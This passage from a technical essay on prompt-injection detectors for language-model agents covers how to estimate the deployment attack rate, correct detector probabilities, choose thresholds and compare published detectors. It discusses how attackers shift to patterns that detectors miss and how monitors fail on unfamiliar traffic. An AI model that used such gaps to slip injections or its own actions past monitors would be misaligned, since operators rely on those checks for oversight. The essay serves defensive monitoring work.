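The attack rate has cancelled out. Attackers use each of these patterns just often enough that flagging it and letting it through give the defender the same expected loss. If they used it more, the defender would always flag it, and if they used it less, the defender would never flag it.

In the paper's numerical example, one agent in five is an attacker, c_fa is 140 and c_d is 120. The likelihood ratio of the contested patterns is 4 × 140/120, or 4.7, and the probability of an attack is 54%. If only one agent in 50 were an attacker and the costs stayed the same, applying the prior-shift correction to the old ratio would give odds of 4.7/49, or a probability of 8.7%. But the remaining attackers would concentrate on the most rewarding patterns, where the ratio would rise to 57 and the probability would stay at 54%. The correction would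 also give 8.7% for the patterns that attackers had abandoned, where the true probability would be zero.

In equilibrium, the defender's best strategy is to rank patterns by how much they would be worth to an attacker and flag everything above a randomly drawn threshold. If the threshold were fixed, attackers would know exactly how much they could do without being flagged. In the example, each extra access to a target gains the attacker one unit and raises the chance of detection by 1/120. Since the attacker loses 120 units if detected, the expected loss cancels the gain, and the attacker has no reason to prefer one contested pattern to another. An operator of language-model agents could adapt this idea by reviewing a random sample of runs and sampling more heavily where an agent's actions could do more harm, such as making large payments, even if the detector's scores are low.

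The exact formulas rest on the strong assumptions that both sides know all the costs, the share of attackers and the behaviour of normal users, that there is only one type of attacker, and that attackers keep their reward when the defender catches them. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this last assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but not for spam that a filter deletes before anyone reads it. By the same logic, the model suits a detector that reviews an agent's runs afterwards better than one that blocks injections before the agent reads them. The model also takes the share of attackers as given, while Cárdenas and Baras's first example lets the attacker choose the rate of attacks but not their style. Real attackers can change both, and some will stop attacking if no attack pattern is worthwhile.

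## Where does the deployment attack rate come from?

Every corrected probability depends on the deployment attack rate, which the operator usually doesn't know. Inputs in deployment arrive without labels, so the operator can't just count the attacks. They have to estimate the rate from the detector's output, label some inputs, or get the rate from another source.

### Correcting the number of flags

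The share of inputs that the detector flags is a poor estimate of the attack rate. The detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs flags 5.1% of its traffic when only 0.1% are attacks. But if its true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are known, the operator can work backwards from the flagged share f to the attack rate π:

$$f = \text{TPR} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

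In the example, f is 0.05085, so π is 0.00085/0.85, or 0.1%. This calculation is called the confusion-matrix method, after the table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues trace the method to epidemiologists in 1966.

Black Box Shift Estimation works for any number of classes. The developer uses labelled examples to measure how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs. The operator then runs the classifier on unlabelled deployment inputs and records the share of each predicted class. Solving a set of linear equations gives the ratio of each class's share in deployment to its share in the labelled examples, which is the ratio that Saerens and colleagues' multiclass correction uses.

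The method assumes label shift, training examples of every class that occurs in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the true- and false-positive rates differ. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only how often the classifier gives each answer.

### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues estimate the rate from the scores themselves:

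1. Start with the share of attacks in the training data.
2. Correct every deployed input's score to the current estimate of the attack rate.
3. Average the corrected scores, and take the average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This method is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general way to fit a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It searches for the attack rate that makes the observed inputs most probable. Besides label shift, it assumes that the classifier's scores are reasonably accurate probabilities at the training ratio and that there are enough new inputs.

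With the detector from the example, trained at 1:1, the estimate starts at 50% and falls to 13.9%, 5.4% and 3.1% in the first three rounds. Five rounds were always enough in Saerens and colleagues' main experiment, but here the estimate is still 1.7% after five. It eventually reaches the correct value of 0.1%, but takes about 160 rounds to get within 10% of that value, so an operator who stops early will overestimate a low rate.

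Saerens and colleagues compared both methods on their small neural network, trained at 1:1. When the first class made up 10% of the test set, expectation-maximisation estimated its share at 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the expectation-maximisation estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. Correcting them with the confusion-matrix estimate raised it to 93.1%.

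A rough estimate was therefore good enough for sorting inputs at a threshold of 0.5. It is less suitable for computing probabilities, since using 14.7% instead of 10% makes the odds 1.55 times their correct value. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same error of 4.7 percentage points would be 47 times the true rate.

The estimates were biased towards 50%, the share in training. Part of the confusion matrix's error probably came from measuring the network's error rates on its training examples, where networks make fewer mistakes than on new data. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, expectation-maximisation gave estimates from 18.0% to 24.8%, and the confusion matrix from 21.5% to 31.3%.

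### Why low rates are hard to estimate

Suppose a detector flags 80% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Attacks contribute 0.08 percentage points to the flagged share and false alarms contribute 0.999, for a total of 1.079%. If the operator believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, the estimated attack rate is 0.23%, more than twice the true 0.1%. If the operator believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is −0.03%.

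To estimate the attack rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the operator would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.016 percentage points, which takes about 1.5 million labelled benign inputs. Shire and Kim tested DeBERTa on about 1,850. Running the detector on more unlabelled traffic wouldn't help, because that would only make the estimate of the flagged share more precise. The false-positive rate also has to be accurate for current traffic, since a few more hard negatives would raise the flagged share just as more attacks would.

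A stricter threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. Suppose the same detector now catches 40% of attacks and flags one benign input in 10,000. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, four in five flags are correct, and a 10% relative error in the false-positive rate moves the estimate only to 0.0975% or 0.1025%. About 100,000 labelled benign inputs would be enough for the 20% margin. The estimate still depends on the true-positive rate. If current attacks are harder to detect, so that the detector catches only 20% of them, the estimate will be half the true rate.

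Expectation-maximisation is just as fragile. It gives a rate above zero only if the likelihood ratios average more than 1 over the traffic. Turing found that they average exactly 1 over benign inputs. With the detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs, one attack per 1,000 inputs raises the average to only 1.015, so the estimate would be zero if all the ratios were 2% too low.

### Newer estimators

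Recent methods improve on both procedures, but mostly in tests that provide little evidence about a single rare class. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* first counts the classes of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining inputs in order of confidence, corrects each score for the class shares counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it beat expectation-maximisation, but it beat a confusion-matrix method only with a calibration method that also corrects bias towards particular classes.

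In the most extreme of these tests, some classes had shares below 1%, but the study reports only the average error over all ten classes. With bias-corrected calibration and 2,500 labelled examples, that error works out to about half a percentage point per class, which is five times an attack rate of 0.1%. The method also counts only the most likely class of each input, so it will count no attacks if no input has a corrected probability of being an attack above 50%, as often happens when attacks are rare.

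Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a prior distribution over the class shares to expectation-maximisation and adjust the prior's shape as the estimate develops. One version updates after every input, so it can follow a stream of traffic. They tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so most shares were well below 1%. In the most imbalanced test, its error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.180, compared with 0.229 for an earlier Bayesian method. But the divergence combines all the classes into one figure and is insensitive to errors in a rare one. With two classes, estimating the rare class's share as 1% when it is actually 0.1% gives a divergence of only 0.007.

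Other Bayesian methods report how uncertain the rate is. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) sorts the scores into bins and estimates the rate together with how often each class falls into each bin. This gives a distribution over possible rates that allows for the limited number of both labelled examples and new inputs. Its intervals were narrower than those of existing methods when the classifier separated the classes well or the labelled set was relatively large. In the tests on real data, each sample held 250 or 1,000 inputs. A sample of 250 can't have an attack rate between zero and 0.4%, so most of these tests couldn't include the rates that matter here. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) replaces the bins with smooth curves, which also works for many classes.

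All these estimators assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested what happens when it changes, using a classifier that sorted product reviews into positive and negative. When they trained it on electronics reviews and applied it to book reviews, with half the reviews positive in both, expectation-maximisation misestimated the share of positives by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 6.5 for averaging the raw scores. The adjustments could also make estimates worse when only one kind of positive review became more or less common, as one kind of attack might when attackers switch methods. In the tests where only the class shares changed, the lowest nonzero share of positives was 10%.

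### Labelling a sample

A random sample of labelled inputs gives an estimate of the attack rate that doesn't depend on the detector, but it needs many labels. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten attacks. If it contains exactly ten, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

The operator can estimate the attack rate more precisely from the same number of labels by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring inputs and reweighting the results. Of the million inputs, the detector flags 50,850, including 900 of the 1,000 attacks. If the operator labels 5,000 flagged inputs and 5,000 unflagged ones, each labelled input represents about 10 flagged inputs or 190 unflagged ones. The flagged sample will contain about 88 attacks, which represent about 900 attacks among all flagged inputs. The standard error (the typical error) of the estimated total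 is about 165 attacks, compared with about 315 for a random sample of 10,000.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the attacks that the detector missed. More than half the time, the unflagged sample will contain no attacks, and a single attack in it adds 190 to the estimate. An operator who labels only flagged inputs will leave out all the missed attacks.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates how much content breaks a platform's rules, using a model's score to choose which items to label. It never uses the score as a label, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the inputs into groups first, then sampling the most informative inputs in each group more often. The groups protect against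 badly calibrated scores, which could otherwise leave parts of the traffic almost unsampled.

Labels can be wrong too. People tend to miss more positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where people label medical images. Positives made up 20% of the images to be labelled and either 20% or 50% of the images used to give labellers feedback. They recommend choosing the share of positives in the feedback images deliberately, asking labellers for probabilities instead of a yes or no, and recalibrating the answers.

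False positives matter even more when attacks are rare. If the true attack rate is 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly marks one benign input in 1,000 as an attack will roughly double the estimate. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) uses language models to label far more items than experts could, and monitors the models' recall and false-positive rate. A prompt injection may also manipulate the model that is labelling it.

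### Incident records and login failures

Incident records take little effort to use, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. They also count incidents rather than inputs, so if an attacker sends the same injection in 500 emails, the records may show one incident even though the detector examined 500 attacks.

Sometimes an operator can estimate the attack rate from how legitimate users behave. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter) does this for password-guessing attacks. Nobody can label these attacks reliably, because a failed login by an attacker can look exactly like one by a user who mistyped. The attackers' share of the traffic can vary between 1% and 50%, but legitimate users of a large service mistype and forget their passwords at a nearly constant rate.

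Let L be the number of successful logins in a batch of traffic, F the number of failed ones, and c the number of failures per success among legitimate users. Guesses rarely succeed (about one in 1,000 at best), so nearly all the successes are legitimate. The legitimate failures therefore number about cL, and the remaining F − cL are attacks:

$$\text{attack odds} = \frac{F - cL}{L(1+c)}$$

If legitimate users fail 7% of the time, c is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. A batch with a million successes and 500,000 failures then contains about 425,000 attacks, and the odds are about 0.4.

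To find c, Herley and Schechter divide the traffic by account, browser or network address and look for the group with the fewest failures per success. Attacks can only raise this ratio, so the lowest value is closest to c. If even that group contains some attacks, the estimate of c is too high and the estimated attack rate is too low.

In one example, legitimate users' logins fail 7% of the time, but the operator believes the rate is 8.26%. The estimate is still accurate for groups with a lot of attack traffic but not for those with little. In a group with a million successes and 10,000 attacks, the operator would estimate that there were no attacks. The method also needs a very large service, preferably one with millions of users, and it doesn't work for attackers who have stolen the right passwords, because their logins often succeed.

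Prompt injections don't leave a comparable record of failures, but an operator could still look for traffic without attacks. If attackers can't write to some of an assistant's sources, the detector's false-positive rate on those sources is the share of their inputs that it flags. The operator can use that rate for other sources only if their ordinary text is similar.

### Attacks that nobody detects

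Suppose attackers invent a new kind of injection that the detector flags only as often as benign text, 5% of the time. If one input in 1,000 is one of these new attacks and another one in 1,000 is a familiar attack, the true attack rate is 0.2%. But the flagged share is the same as if the new attacks were benign, so the confusion-matrix method still gives 0.1%. The new attacks hardly change the probabilities for flagged inputs. Among unflagged inputs, however, the share of attacks is about 0.11%, roughly ten times the 0.01% the operator would calculate.

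Expectation-maximisation will also miss these attacks if their scores are distributed like those of benign inputs. Incident records will miss them unless they do visible harm. Labelling a random sample can find them only if the labellers recognise them. Developers can plant attacks to measure how many the detector misses, but this works only for the kinds of attack they think of. Any estimate of the attack rate therefore covers only attacks that some person or program could recognise.

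### Deciding without knowing the rate

An operator can often make a good decision without settling on one number. The simplest approach is to report the results for a range of rates:

| Attack rate | Probability for a likelihood ratio of 18 | Probability for a likelihood ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Although the probabilities vary widely with the attack rate, the decision whether to flag an input may stay the same. If a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag an input with a ratio of 99 whenever the attack rate is above about one in 2,000. An operator who is sure that the rate is between one in 1,500 and one in 100 can therefore flag that input without a better estimate. For a ratio of 18, the decision changes at a rate of about one in 360, which lies inside that range,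 so a better estimate would be worth getting.

The operator can also put a probability distribution on the rate. If they consider the three rates in the table equally likely, the average rate is 0.37%. For a single input with a ratio of 99, applying Bayes' rule to this average gives a 27% chance of an attack. Averaging the three probabilities in the table's last column gives 20%, which is too low because a suspicious input is some evidence that attacks are common.

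The average rate is enough for a decision about one input, but an operator planning ahead, such as deciding how many reviewers to hire, needs the whole distribution of rates. The expected number of attacks in a million inputs is 3,700, but the actual number could be around 100 or around 10,000.

The attack rate may also be easier to estimate separately for each context. In Herley and Schechter's hypothetical example, attackers know 80% of a service's accounts, and the odds of an attack are 0.42 for those accounts and zero for the others. A failed login with one of the 100 most common passwords has a likelihood ratio of 194, which raises the odds to 81 for the accounts attackers know and leaves them at zero for the rest.

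The calculation must include context only once. Suppose a detector's ratio for a suspicious text is 18, and web pages are three times as common among attacks as among benign inputs. A detector that also sees the source will report a ratio of 54 for that text on a web page. If the operator then applies prior odds of 1:99 for web pages, the probability comes out at 35% instead of the correct 15%, because both the ratio and the prior include the effect of the source. The operator can either hide the source from the detector and keep the web-page prior, or use the overall attack rate with the ratio of 54.

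Saerens and colleagues mention a method that needs no estimate of the attack rate. It plans for the least favourable prior, the attack rate at which the best decision rule has the highest expected loss. Cárdenas and Baras's operator, who ignores some alarms at random, uses this method. For the detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs, with misses 20 times as bad as false alarms, the least favourable prior is about 32%. The matching strategy is to flag an input regardless of the detector's output with a probability of about two-thirds, and otherwise follow the detector. This limits the expected loss to 0.68 units per input at any attack rate, but when one input in 1,000 is an attack, following the detector alone has an expected loss of 0.05.

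The method is more useful if the operator first rules out implausible rates. If the rate must lie between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the least favourable rate is one in 100, and the operator should act on every flag. At that rate, the expected loss per input is about 0.07 units if the operator follows the detector and 0.20 if they ignore it. If the true rate is one in 1,000, those losses are 0.05 and 0.02, so following the detector loses 0.03 units more per input than ignoring it.

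## When is retraining, recalibrating or a fixed false-alarm limit the better choice?

An operator who is unsure of the attack rate, or of whether each class still looks as it did in training, has three alternatives to correcting the odds. The developers can retrain the detector at the deployment ratio, or recalibrate its scores on labelled inputs from deployment. Alternatively, the operator can stop using probabilities and set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of benign traffic.

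| Course | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the odds | Training odds and attack rate | Each class looks as it did in training, and the scores are calibrated |
| Retrain on the old examples in new proportions | Training data and attack rate | Each class looks as it did in training |
| Retrain on new labelled traffic | Many labelled inputs, including many attacks | Traffic stays like the new sample |
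| Recalibrate on labelled traffic | Labelled inputs, including perhaps 100 attacks or more | A given score keeps the meaning it had in the sample |
| Set a false-positive limit | A few hundred benign inputs or more | Benign traffic stays like the sample |

Recalibration corrects a wrong prior and overconfident scores in one step, without a separate estimate of the attack rate. However, it requires enough labeled attacks, which are difficult to find, whereas a false-positive limit can be set without any. Only retraining can make the detector better at ranking attacks above benign inputs.

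### Retraining on the same examples

Retraining on the old examples in new proportions would give the same probabilities as correcting the odds if the data were unlimited and the fit were perfect. With real data, retraining this way wastes examples. Developers with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs who want a ratio of 1:999 must either throw away all but one of the attacks or use each benign input 999 times.

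Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, used three collections of photographs to compare retraining with correcting the odds. Their networks were small by today's standards. In most tests, they trained on a collection where a few classes had many images and most had few, then tested on equal numbers from each class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, they also did the reverse. For retraining, they drew the training images in the same class proportions as the test set. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly.

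| Collection and shift | Unchanged | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uneven to even | 31.7% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100, even to uneven | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

The correction did best in all four tests, and in three of them retraining did no better than leaving the network unchanged. I suspect the retrained networks memorised the few images of the rare classes because training repeated them so often, but the study didn't test this. Each retraining result also comes from a single run, whereas the other figures are averages over five or ten networks.

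Sipka and colleagues also compared dividing by each class's share of the training labels with dividing by the network's average score for that class over the training images. On Places365, the average scores gave the 33.0% in the table, while the label shares gave 28.0%, with results that varied a lot between networks. The two divisors can differ only if the network fails Richard and Lippmann's check on average scores.

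### Later tests with one rare outcome

Accuracy over hundreds of classes is weak evidence about the probability of one rare event. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Tipping the Balance*, using ten medical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The outcomes included death within 48 hours in intensive care (4.6% of records) and low blood sugar (1.85%). They trained each model at the original ratio and again at 1:1, which they reached by undersampling the more common class, repeating the rarer cases or generating artificial ones with SMOTE. They tested all the models at the original ratio.

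Balancing did not improve the ranking, as AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01 depending on the method, and the Brier score got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. A developer who already has plenty of labelled data from the deployment population should therefore train at its natural ratio, so no correction for the training ratio is needed. But Andersen and colleagues did not apply the prior-shift correction to the balanced models, so we can't tell how much of the Brier score's worsening it would have reversed. Their blood-sugar dataset also has about 68,000 low readings among its 3.7 million measurements, and few developers of attack detectors have that many real attacks.

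Recalibration also uses up training data. In his comparison of resampling methods, Zewen Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it. For models trained without resampling, using only the remaining 70% lowered AUROC by 0.011. On the data set with 70 negatives for every positive, Platt scaling after SMOTE gave a calibration error of 0.004, compared with 0.008 for models trained without resampling. I wouldn't put much weight on that difference, because the set has only 34 positives and a model that always predicted a probability of zero would have an error of 0.014.

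### Why researchers report detection at 1%

Much recent work on prompt injection reports the share of attacks that a detector catches when it flags 1% of benign inputs, rather than estimating the probability of an attack. When attacks are rare, this false-positive rate largely determines the number of alerts. Using the same rate for every detector also makes them comparable when their scores are on different scales.

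AUROC is a poor substitute for the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of ordinary traffic. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (12.8% against 20.4%). At its default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of benign inputs, and the threshold had to rise to 0.99988 to bring that down to about 1%. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), one hybrid detector had an average AUROC of 0.91 on data like its training set but caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

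A 1% false-alarm limit is still loose when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 9.1% of the inputs flagged at that limit would be attacks, even if the detector caught every one. Jacob and colleagues also tested stricter limits on their own detector, which had an AUROC of 0.998. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision at one attack per 1,000 |
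|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 176 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 951 | 49% |

### Choosing the threshold in advance

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, October 2026) applied the 1% standard to fifteen detectors that screen what an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be benign. Liu then planted attacks and replayed the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows five of the detectors.

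| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught at 1%, AgentDojo | Same, τ-bench | Same, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
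| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. It did best on BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but detection rates on one benchmark only weakly predicted those on the next. An operator can therefore learn more from testing for false alarms than from a published detection rate.

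Zhuowen Liu warns that he picked each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs he used to measure the detector, which makes the result look better than it should. Anyone deploying the detector has to pick the threshold in advance. The main AgentDojo test had only 585 benign outputs, so each of those thresholds depends on about six false alarms. Jacob and colleagues also set their thresholds on the evaluation data, and write that they should have used separate validation data.

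Separate data are not enough if the operator leaves no margin. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and each time chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate within 5%. The true rate was over the limit about half the time. Their remedy is to allow fewer false alarms in the sample. If m of n held-out benign inputs score above the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds a limit α is at most

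$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

and the operator picks the largest m that keeps this below, say, 5%. With 1,000 benign inputs and a limit of 1%, m is 4, although 1% of 1,000 is 10. The case m = 0 is the rule of three: a 1% limit takes at least 299 benign inputs, and a 0.1% limit at least 2,995.

This guarantee holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm limit on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which uses a language model's internal state as it processes the prompt, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the users' prompts, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on real users' prompts came closer to the limit, but at those thresholds the detectors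 mostly missed whole families of attacks.

Real traffic contains some unlabelled attacks, which raise the threshold and make it too strict. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this effect when the labels are noisy. The effect is small if attacks are rare. Suppose an operator flags the top 1% of all traffic with a detector that catches about three-quarters of attacks at that threshold. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the true false-positive rate is about 0.93%.

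### 100,000 inputs a day

Suppose a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.98, examines 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its natural log-likelihood-ratios are normally distributed for each class, with a mean of 4.5 for attacks and −4.5 for benign inputs, and a standard deviation of 3 for both. These figures are consistent with calibrated ratios, but van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) warn in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* that real ratios may well not be normal, particularly where false alarms must be few.

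One operator sets a 1% false-positive limit, and another flags every input with a corrected probability of at least 10%. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the second rule requires a likelihood ratio of at least 999/9 = 111. The table also covers other attack rates, assuming the second operator knows the rate and updates the correction.

| Attacks per day | 1% limit: false alarms | 1% limit: attacks caught | 10% rule: false alarms | 10% rule: attacks caught |
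|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 750 | 1,064 | 758 |
| 100 | 999 | 75 | 107 | 47 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 6 | 2 |

With 100 attacks a day, the 1% limit produces 1,074 alerts, of which 7% are real attacks. The 10% rule produces 154 alerts, of which 31% are real attacks. The extra 920 alerts catch 28 more attacks, which is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm.

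With a 1% false-alarm limit, the operator never has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. This is convenient, but it is also the method's main weakness. At 100 attacks a day, the limit gives the best threshold only if a miss is about 84 times as bad as a false alarm. The required ratio is about 8 at 1,000 attacks a day and about 840 at ten, but the actual harm of a miss relative to a false alarm doesn't change that much just because there are fewer attacks.

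A fixed limit also gives no probability for an individual alert. In the example, an input just above the 1% threshold has a 1.2% chance of being an attack, while the highest-scoring inputs are almost certain to be attacks. Reviewers can work through the alerts in order of score, but they can't use the limit to decide where to stop. An operator also can't easily add other evidence. If two detectors each have a 1% limit and both flag an input, the combined false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, and without their detection rates the operator has no likelihood ratio to multiply by the prior odds.

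A fixed false-alarm limit is much less sensitive to miscalibrated scores. Doubling every log-likelihood ratio would increase false alarms under the 10% rule from 107 to about 1,115 a day. The 1% limit would still produce the same alerts, because doubling doesn't change the ranking.

The operator can use each method to check the other. At 100 attacks a day, the 10% rule is equivalent to a false-positive limit of 0.107%, and the operator would expect about 154 alerts a day. If there are 1,000 instead, the scores are overconfident, the benign traffic has changed or attacks have become far more common. Labelling a few dozen of the alerts will usually show whether the extra alerts are attacks. If they aren't, the operator should use a measured false-positive limit until the developers have recalibrated the scores.
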